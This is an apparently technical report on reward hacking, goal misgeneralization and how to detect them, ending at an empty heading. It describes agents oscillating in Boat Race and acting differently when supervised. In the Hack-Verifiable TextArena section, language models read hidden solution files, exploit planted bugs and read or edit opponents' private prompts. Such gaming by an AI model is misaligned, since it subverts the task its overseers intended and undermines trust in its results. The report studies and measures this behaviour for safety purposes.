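The Instruct model's original behaviour was not reward hacking, although the paper also describes it as a clear exploit. Reward hacking requires a high reward, and the model's observed reward was −19.9, when perfect oscillation earns 25. It was mostly moving in the wrong direction or bumping into walls. With the goal stated, its observed reward was 6.8 and its hidden score was 22.0, which looks like clumsy lapping. An agent that exploited the arrows well would have a much higher observed reward and a hidden score near zero.

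In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash more about the same levels, including the layout and how actions worked, but not the safety objective. Both models completed laps in Boat Race by default. When Claude reflected on its rewards after each round and rewrote its own instructions, its median hidden score fell from 20 to −10. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but the observed reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so by this report's definition it was a failure to earn reward.

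Information about the hidden objective had a clearer effect than exploration prompts. In Absent Supervisor, Gallego gave the models a warning after any step that was dangerous under the hidden score. With these warnings, Gemini took the detour in the final round of every run and got a hidden score of 41, compared with a median of 17 under a fixed prompt. Claude's median rose less, from 17 to 25.

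Çağatan and Zhao are more careful about inferring a model's intentions when it scores well than when it scores badly. In a level called Safe Interruptibility, a tile on the route to the goal may freeze the agent for the rest of the episode, and the designers don't want the agent to disable the tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a near-perfect hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. They rightly don't conclude that it respected interruptions. The same caution should apply before anyone accuses a model of cheating because it walked over an unexplained punishment tile.

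The trained models in Boat Race meet the definition of reward hacking, because they earned nearly the maximum reward without completing laps. But they had no way to learn that laps mattered. Leike and colleagues asked in 2017 how an agent was supposed to know that stepping back and forth was not an equally valid way to earn the reward, and this is no easier to know in the text version. The models' reward hacking is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would ignore a goal it understood.

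Testing that would require stating the goal during training as well, or even forbidding the exploit. Boat Race would be a good place to try it because completing laps and using the exploit earn the same observed reward, so a model told to complete laps could do so without losing any points.

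## Testing whether an agent solved the intended task

The oscillating models in Boat Race were easy to catch because the level had a hidden score that counted clockwise steps. Most games have no such score, or have one that covers only the failures its designers thought of. Designers can still watch the agent play, change the levels, pose the same problem in another form, or plant a loophole and see whether the agent uses it, though an agent can pass one of these tests and fail another.

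### Watching replays

People discovered several of the exploits described earlier, such as the StarCraft handover, by watching the agents play. This takes time, so people usually watch only a sample. If an exploit occurs in 1% of episodes, someone who watches 100 random replays has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Starting with the episodes that earned the most reward works better, since an exploit that training has reinforced probably earns a high reward. Designers who have a hidden score can compute it for every episode and watch those where it falls furthest below the reward. But a hidden score can only help detect what it measures, so a count of boxes stuck in corners would not reveal a player who walks through walls.

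Language models often write out their reasoning, so an inspector can examine that as well as their actions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records of the two models playing unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

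In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions, although its reasoning showed that it had misunderstood the controls. It believed that clicking teleported the active character, but the level was forgiving enough that Opus won anyway. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus instead clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered. A verifier that checked only the first level would have given Opus full credit despite its misunderstanding of the controls. Opus was not reward hacking, since it was trying to win and broke nothing.

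Written reasoning isn't always available or reliable. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode designed to draw out explanations. The games whose reasoning it analysed were therefore not the ones it scored. A model's explanation may also not reflect how it chose its move, as the earlier chess experiments showed. Using a language model to read the records saves labour but can introduce mistakes. Roth and colleagues observe that earlier work on reward hacking relied mostly on human experts, who are slow, or on language-model judges, which can be unreliable.

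Some failures don't show up in replays. A Sokoban agent that has memorized a solution makes the same moves as one that has worked it out, so testers have to change the level to tell the two apart.

### CoinRun and the wrong goal

The best-known demonstration of this is several years old and used small neural networks rather than language models. It used CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and ends the episode, and nothing else earns a reward.

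In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels where a coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents became good at reaching it. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

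The reward in this experiment was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and it earned points only when it did. But on every training level, running to the right led to the coin, so the reward could not distinguish between learning to seek the coin and learning to go right, which was apparently easier.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. In reward hacking the reward stays high, but the CoinRun agents' reward fell when they stopped doing the intended task. They had done that task throughout training, so comparing their reward with a hidden score on the training levels would have found nothing wrong.

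An agent that simply fell into a pit on the new levels would also earn a low reward, so the definition has to separate pursuing the wrong goal from plain incompetence. Langosco and colleagues do this by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" compares two probabilities of a player's trajectory. The first is its probability if the player is pursuing some reward function $R$, averaged over many candidates, each weighted by its prior plausibility $\eta(R)$. The second is its probability if the player is following some policy $d$ not optimized for any goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second.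 These sums are impractical to compute for most games. The paper computes them in a small gridworld and judges the CoinRun agents by their behaviour.

An agent can get the coin without trying to, so judging its goal by its behaviour requires a baseline. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference could arise because the trained agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava, and notes that it ran straight past coins. Langosco and colleagues similarly measured how often an agent would run into a coin it could not see.

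#### What has to vary

Testing an agent on new seeds shows only how it handles the things that the seed changes. The levels in these experiments varied a great deal, and the 2023 agent trained on 100,000 of them, far too many to memorize, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent still learned to find coins anywhere.

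In the maze experiments, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept going there when the researchers moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese in different places within a region around that corner, so that going to the exact corner did not always work. The agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned rewards. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers changed the game to have twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward.

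Testing an agent on a changed level sometimes shows only that the designers never decided what they wanted. One agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 attempts, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and training did not distinguish between those goals.

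Testing on changed levels also fails to expose an exploit that works on all of them. A boat that has learned to circle respawning targets may well find a similar cluster on a new course and still score highly.

### Unseen games and ARC-AGI-3

If designers can't predict which feature an agent relies on, they can change the whole game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on an ARC Prize Foundation benchmark, describes 135 turn-based puzzle games made for this purpose. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win.

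The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game unlike existing games and the others in the set. In practice, they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two completed every level on their first encounter.

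Twenty-five of the games are public and 110 are private. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should help less. The foundation refuses to count public scores as evidence of progress. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had recorded.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives another example of uneven performance, using wrappers that researchers designed with three public games in mind and the foundation then tried on the rest. One wrapper raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as clear evidence that success on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones. However, neither game is among the three the researchers reportedly targeted, so the result shows that the wrapper's benefit varied between games, but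 not that familiarity explains the difference.

#### Efficiency as part of the score

An agent that tries every possible action may eventually win without understanding anything. The benchmark therefore compares the number of actions an agent takes on a level, $a$, with the number taken by a fairly efficient human, $h$. The agent's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above full marks. If the human needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent scores 1%. Later levels count for more, because an agent can sometimes pass the first by luck.

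Before accepting a game, the foundation also ran random players on it for up to a million steps. It rejected any game in which a random player could beat a level after the introductory one. This protects against lucky wins but not against an agent that searches for bugs.

The efficiency score could even favour an agent that exploits a bug. The report considers a level that takes a person 20 actions and that an agent completes in two by using an exploit. The score is capped, so this doesn't distort the average, but the agent still gets full marks. A low action count can come from skill or from a bug, and a reviewer needs a replay to tell which.

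#### From below 1% to 100%

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model on the official leaderboard, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By November, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

Part of this rise came from changes to the wrapper. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly and found that the official wrapper discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The wrapper also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that an average human tester scored 48%.

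ARC Prize now reports results with two kinds of wrapper. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's results page, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) news report on the year's competition.

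| Model | Standard wrapper | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The wrapper affects the models' ranking as well as their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard wrapper, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score overall. A model that fails on a new game may have misunderstood it or been unable to remember what it had learned.

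High scores are easier to interpret. The games were private, so the models could not have memorized solutions, and they had to infer the goal as well as reach it. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also found that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves, which suggests that it was not relying on lucky bugs.

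Even if the test games are private, a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train on them, and the test would not show how much it had prepared. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, whether intentionally or not. Those puzzles use numbers to stand for colours, and Gemini 3's reasoning mentioned the right colours although its prompt had not explained the code. This suggests that the model had seen many such puzzles in training. A win after such preparation would still be genuine, but it would be weaker evidence about how the model would handle an entirely different kind of task.

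The leading models have nearly saturated the benchmark. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch a successor in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### The same problem in another form

An altered-form test changes only the details of a task that should not matter. Helff and colleagues used one on logic puzzles, rather than games, to detect the shortcut described at the beginning, where models listed each train's direction instead of giving the general rule.

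Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A weak verifier that checks only whether the predicted directions are correct accepts either the rule that trains with red cars go east or a list of each train's direction.

The test renames every train and car and keeps the colours and other attributes. It then checks the model's original answer against the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works. The list fails, because there is no longer a train called train0. If $T$ is the puzzle, $T'$ is the renamed version and $H$ is the model's answer, the answer is a shortcut when

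$$V(T, H) = 1 \quad \text{but} \quad V(T', H) = 0$$

The model answers only once, so a failure can't come from confusion over the new names. The test also works on commercial models because it doesn't require access to the model's weights or reasoning.

Some shortcuts were hard to spot by eye. GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it contains one of several cars, and then identified each car by name. Someone skimming the output could mistake this for a real rule, but renaming the cars exposes the shortcut.

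The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles in four difficulty tiers. The table gives results for the hardest 250, followed by the number of shortcuts in all 1,000. "Solved" means the answer also passed after the renaming.

| Model | Hard puzzles solved | Hard puzzles passed by a shortcut | All shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 23.6% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7.2% | 32 |
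| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 2.8% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 0 |

With the weak verifier, GPT-5 nano would have passed about 77% of the hard puzzles and GPT-5 about 50%. After the renaming, GPT-5 nano solved 3%.

About nine in ten shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. More reasoning also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini used none at low effort and 83 at high effort, while the share of hard puzzles it solved properly rose from 8% to 44%. The extra reasoning seems to have helped the model find both rules and ways around them.

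Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because none of the models trained without it took any. But two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR also took none, while Olmo 3.1, which had the same training for longer, took 13. GPT-5 nano produced almost three-quarters of all the shortcuts, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with rewards from the weak verifier and the other with rewards from the strict one, which uses the renamed puzzle. In the first run, the two verifiers gave similar rewards until about step 250. The weak verifier's reward then kept climbing while the strict verifier's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.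 The size of the gap is uncertain because there was only one run of each kind, but the weak verifier clearly rewarded a habit that the strict one did not.

Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train by its combination of colours and lengths, and join the descriptions with "or". This would be as useless as a list of names, but it would pass because renaming doesn't change colours or lengths.

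The idea works less well in games. Designers can rotate a Sokoban level or swap its colours, but the agent then has to play again, and it may fail because the level looks unfamiliar rather than because it had memorized the old one. The comparison is cleaner when the agent's output is a program for playing the game, because the designers can run the same program on both versions. An altered version would still not expose the oscillation in Boat Race, because oscillating earns just as much on a mirrored track.

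### Planted loopholes

Researchers who inspect replays have to work out afterwards whether an agent cheated. Roth and colleagues avoid this by planting loopholes themselves and having the software record when an agent uses one. Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, was released in May 2026 and builds on TextArena, a collection of text games that includes Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship.

The wrapper adds a simulated file system to each game. Besides making moves in the game, the agent can list, read, move and write files without using up turns. Most of the files are harmless, but some contain a loophole. For each loophole, the designers write a function $h$ that takes what the agent has observed and done as input, and returns 1 if the action uses the loophole and 0 otherwise, so no person or language model has to judge the trajectory.

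The table gives the average rate at which twelve models used each of the four types, with the lowest and highest rate for any model.

| Loophole | What the wrapper flags | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading a file that contains the answer | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Logical bug | Exploiting a planted flaw in the game's code | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Opponent's prompt, reading | Opening a file with the opponent's private instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% |
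| Opponent's prompt, editing | Writing text that the wrapper passes to the opponent | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

The bugs relax a rule of the game. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, a player must never put a larger disk on a smaller one, but the faulty code allows it, so the puzzle can be solved in far fewer moves.

#### Hack rate and hack-free win rate

The hack rate is the share of trajectories in which the agent uses at least one loophole. A trajectory here is one or more consecutive games, and the agent remembers the earlier ones. The rate therefore depends on the number of games per trajectory. An agent with an independent 10% chance of hacking each game would have a hack rate of 10% over single games but 27% over trajectories of three.

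The hack-free win rate is the share of games the agent wins among those in which it does not hack. If $W$ is 1 for a win and $H$ is 1 for a hack, it estimates

$$P(W = 1 \mid H = 0)$$

The hack-free win rate, which counts only games where the model didn't hack, is meant to measure skill without loopholes, but it can overstate the skill of a model that hacks mainly when a game is hard. Suppose a model plays 50 easy games and 50 hard ones, and without hacking would win 80% of the easy games and 20% of the hard ones, or half overall. If it hacks 30 of the hard games, 50 of the remaining 70 are easy, and its hack-free win rate is about 63%.

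Each of the twelve models played 21 games, with five three-game trajectories for each combination of game and type of loophole. Hack rates averaged 17.2% and ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Hack-free win rates averaged 52.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at 58.3%, and a hack rate of 9.5%. All twelve models predate the ones that now lead ARC-AGI-3.

Better players did not clearly hack more. Across the twelve models, the correlation between how well a model played and how often it hacked is about 0.33. It drops to about 0.08 without Gemma 4 31B, which was the weakest player and seldom hacked.

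#### Difficulty, memory and instructions

Five of the models played versions of Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, the number of guesses allowed fell from six to two. For most models and games, the hack rate rose with each increase in difficulty. Models hacked less when the loophole was harder to find. In a Wordle experiment, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always read the solution file when the prompt gave its location, but never did when they had to look for it.

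To study memory, Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row. The models often played several games before their first hack, and after it they almost always hacked again. The researchers call hacking "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the model learns where the answer is from the first hack, and using it again takes little effort.

The comparison also exaggerates the effect of the first hack, because some trajectories may have been more prone to hacking from the start. If half the trajectories hacked in every game and the other half hacked in none, the overall rate would be 50% and the rate after an earlier hack would be 100%, even though no hack had caused another. One way to separate these explanations would be to remove the memory of the hack but keep the memory of the game.

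The researchers also varied the instructions. Some prompts only told the model to win, some added that it must follow the rules, and some explicitly forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. The hack rate fell at each step for all five models but did not reach zero overall. Pressuring models by telling them that they would be rewarded or punished, or even replaced if they lost, barely changed the hack rate, though Claude and Gemini hacked less under more pressure. Describing the opponent as weak or strong also made little difference.

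#### Whether opening a file is cheating

The standard Wordle prompt says that the agent can access the user's files, lists the commands for doing so, and mentions that these commands don't use up turns. It does not forbid reading anything. Looking around and opening a file could therefore be a reasonable interpretation of the prompt, especially if the prompt gave the file's location. The wrapper flags the hack as soon as the model reads the answer, even if the model never uses it.

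Roth and colleagues deliberately left the instructions ambiguous, because real instructions rarely list everything an agent must not do. They acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. In Minesweeper, for example, the planted bug reveals the mines when a player selects an already open square, which is easy to do by mistake.

They argue that most hacks were deliberate, because models repeated them and often described the plan in their written reasoning. In one record, o3 wrote that it could cheat by ignoring the rules for a while. In a bargaining game, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the file with its opponent's instructions to find out the lowest offer the opponent would accept. These are selected examples, though, and don't show how many of the flagged hacks were like them.

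In one record, Gemini and the researchers differed on what was acceptable. Gemini noticed that the Wordle program filled in short guesses with letters from the secret word. It decided not to use this because that would break the rules of the game, but then started looking for where the program stored the word. It apparently thought the rules of Wordle limited its guesses but not what it could read.

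The four types therefore differ in how strongly they suggest misconduct. Putting a large disk on a small one breaks a rule the model was given. Writing false instructions to an opponent is manipulation under almost any interpretation. Reading an exposed file is ambiguous under the standard prompt but much less so when the prompt forbids hacking, so the hacks that persisted under that prompt are the most worrying.

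Some flagged actions also don't meet this report's definition of reward hacking, which requires a high reward. Reading the solution file reliably helped models win, but they failed to turn some of the bugs into a win.

#### Predicting unplanted loopholes

How a model responds to one planted loophole hardly predicts how it responds to another. This is discouraging, because planted loopholes would be most useful if they predicted what a model would do with one that nobody knew about. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of trajectories. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of exploiting bugs but edited its opponent's prompt far more often than any other model. Across the twelve models, the correlation between reading solutions and exploiting bugs is about zero. Some of this is noise, because each model's bug rate comes from about 25 trajectories and a single hack changes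 it by about 4 percentage points. But Roth and colleagues also conclude that a model's behaviour in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another.

Planted loopholes also test a narrow kind of discovery, because the agent finds them by reading files. Box surfing and the hallucinated Oracle came from long experience in a game whose code the agents never saw. A model that leaves a file called "game_solution.txt" alone may be keeping to the intended task or avoiding what looks like a trap, and it might behave differently with a bug that looked like part of the game.

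Designers could use planted loopholes to estimate how many hacks their other tests miss. The wrapper records each time an agent exploits a planted loophole, so designers can give the same trajectories to human reviewers or a language-model judge and count how many of these hacks they catch. If the reviewers or judge catch 15 of 20, they would probably also miss at least a quarter of the hacks that exploit unplanted loopholes, and perhaps many more, since they would not know what to look for.

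## Repairing rewards and environments, and what theory guarantees

Once a test has exposed an exploit, designers can change the reward, the environment or the training method. Ideally, an agent could never increase the repaired reward by doing the intended task worse, but almost no rewards have this property. Weaker guarantees are available, though they all require some information about the intended task from outside the reward.

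### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition that compares two reward functions, such as an observed reward and a hidden score, over a set of policies. The two are hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi') > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) \quad \text{but} \quad J_{\text{hid}}(\pi') < J_{\text{hid}}(\pi)$$

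where $J$ is a policy's expected return. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then look like an improvement and make things worse.

In Absent Supervisor, the gridworld with a punishment tile on the direct route, always taking the shortcut earns an observed reward of 32 and a hidden score of 17. Always taking the detour earns 41 on both measures, and taking the detour only under supervision earns 44 and 29. The rewards are hackable because switching from always taking the detour to taking it only under supervision raises the observed reward by 3 but lowers the hidden score by 12. They would be unhackable if the agent could only choose between always taking the shortcut and always taking the detour, because the detour is better on both measures.

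Unhackability is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because the definition allows policies with different hidden scores to earn the same observed reward. In Boat Race, completing laps and oscillating earn the same observed reward. If these are the only two policies considered, the observed reward and the hidden score count as unhackable, yet the models that Çağatan and Zhao trained ended up oscillating.

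### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order. A proxy that simplifies the true reward in any nontrivial way is therefore hackable.

The proof relies on the fact that return is a weighted sum. Let $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Then

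$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A reward function assigns a fixed weight to each of these visit counts. An agent that can choose any action probabilities can change its visit counts slightly in many directions. Unless the returns under the two rewards rise fastest in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one return and lowers the other.

In Absent Supervisor, let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes the detour under supervision and $q$ the probability that it does so unsupervised. The returns are

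$$J_{\text{obs}} = 32 + 12p - 3q \qquad\qquad J_{\text{hid}} = 17 + 12p + 12q$$

Any reduction in $q$, however small, raises the observed reward and lowers the hidden score. The same tradeoff exists among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy. The policy with $p = 1$ and $q = 1/3$ has an observed reward of 43, within 1 point of the maximum, and a hidden score of 33. The policy with the maximum observed reward of 44 has a hidden score of 29.

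Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies can make a proxy reward unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot must either clean each room or leave it, a proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A plan with a higher proxy reward cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms, and the kitchen can at most cancel that advantage. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone, worth 1 point to the owner, than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, worth 2.

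The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 points on the proxy and 1 point on its owner's measure. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 points on both, so it scores higher on the proxy while doing worse for its owner.

According to the paper, any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that this also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. If they do, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant along that line, so no useful simplification is possible. The same paper shows that a finite set of policies gives no comparable guarantee when the fault is in a learned model of the game instead of the reward.

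The finite result offers designers little practical help because language models choose their outputs at random, and because designers may be unable to find an unhackable proxy even if one exists.

However, a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking, because the definition covers every pair of policies, including ones that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably too strict, since a dishwashing agent whose reward ranks solving climate change below clean dishes is very unlikely to find a solution to climate change. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues advise limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimization, and validating a trained policy before using it.

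### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observe that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy relative to a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy reward $\tilde R$ must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits.

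They say hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy, which is a narrower definition than this report uses. If the untrained model is the reference, the 7B model in Boat Race did not hack, because its hidden score rose from −23 to about 0.

Their remedy is to keep the trained policy's visits close to the reference policy's. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time, with discounting, that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The distance between the two policies is

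$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)} - 1$$

which grows quickly when the trained policy spends time where the reference policy rarely goes. If $J$ is now the average reward per step, weighted by discounting, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

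The left side is the true improvement, which nobody can measure during training. The right side contains the improvement in the proxy minus a penalty for distance. If the right side is positive, the true reward must have improved. This leads to a training objective:

$$\text{maximize}\quad J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

For example, suppose that in a boat race the reference player spends 1% of the time in a lagoon, and the correlation is 0.8. If a trained boat spends 2% of its time there and otherwise behaves like the reference player, the penalty is about 0.06 standard deviations of the proxy. If it spends half its time circling in the lagoon, the penalty is about 2.95 standard deviations, so its score has to rise by more than that before the bound guarantees any real improvement.

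RLHF commonly uses a different penalty, based on how much the probabilities of individual actions have changed. This penalty can miss gradual drift. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions but produced blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a similar guarantee.

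They tested both penalties in one gridworld and three simulators:

- In the gridworld, which comes from Leike and colleagues' 2017 set, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.
- In the traffic simulator, some self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. Training on it led the cars to block a motorway's on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and the ramps at a standstill.
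- In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In the glucose simulator, the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions (KL) | Penalty on visits (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
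|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone was much worse than not training at all. The penalty on visits prevented this in every environment, but it gave up more performance in some than in others. In traffic and glucose, it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator it achieved only 11%, presumably because good lockdown policies differ greatly from the reference policy. In the gridworld it did better than training on the true reward, which suggests that the agent trained on the true reward had not found the best policy.

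These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. The formula for $\lambda$ has the same problem, since estimating $r$ requires knowing the true reward on at least a sample of behaviour. The method also needs a decent reference policy. It discourages all unfamiliar behaviour, so a Go program kept close to human play would be unlikely to exploit a flawed reward, but it would also be less likely to find Move 37.

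### How accepted errors spread

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the proxy is a verifier that accepts some wrong answers. Moya and colleagues, whose model gave fewer correct answers as its reward rose, also worked out when this happens. Let $p$ now be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$, assuming the verifier never rejects a correct one. It falls when

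$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change. If the verifier accepts 70% of answers and half of those are wrong, 35% of answers are correct. If $p$ and $q$ each rise by 2 percentage points, the reward improves but the share of correct answers falls to 34.6%.

Whether $q$ rises depends on how the model's parameters link different kinds of answer. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. In an idealized version of training with exact gradients, the ratio of accepted errors ($p_H$) to correct answers ($p_G$) changes at the rate

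$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

The term with $q$ is never negative, so accepted errors tend to reinforce themselves as they become more common. The other term can help or hurt. It is positive when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. For instance, a model that gets better at copying digits from its prompt might make fewer slips but also copy a misleading hint more often.

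The starting share of errors can therefore determine the outcome. In a small simulated task, Moya and colleagues began training with errors making up 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted answers. Correctness improved throughout at 10% and declined from the start at 50%. At 30%, it improved and then declined, so someone who saw only the early results would have concluded that training was working.

### Using audits to correct training

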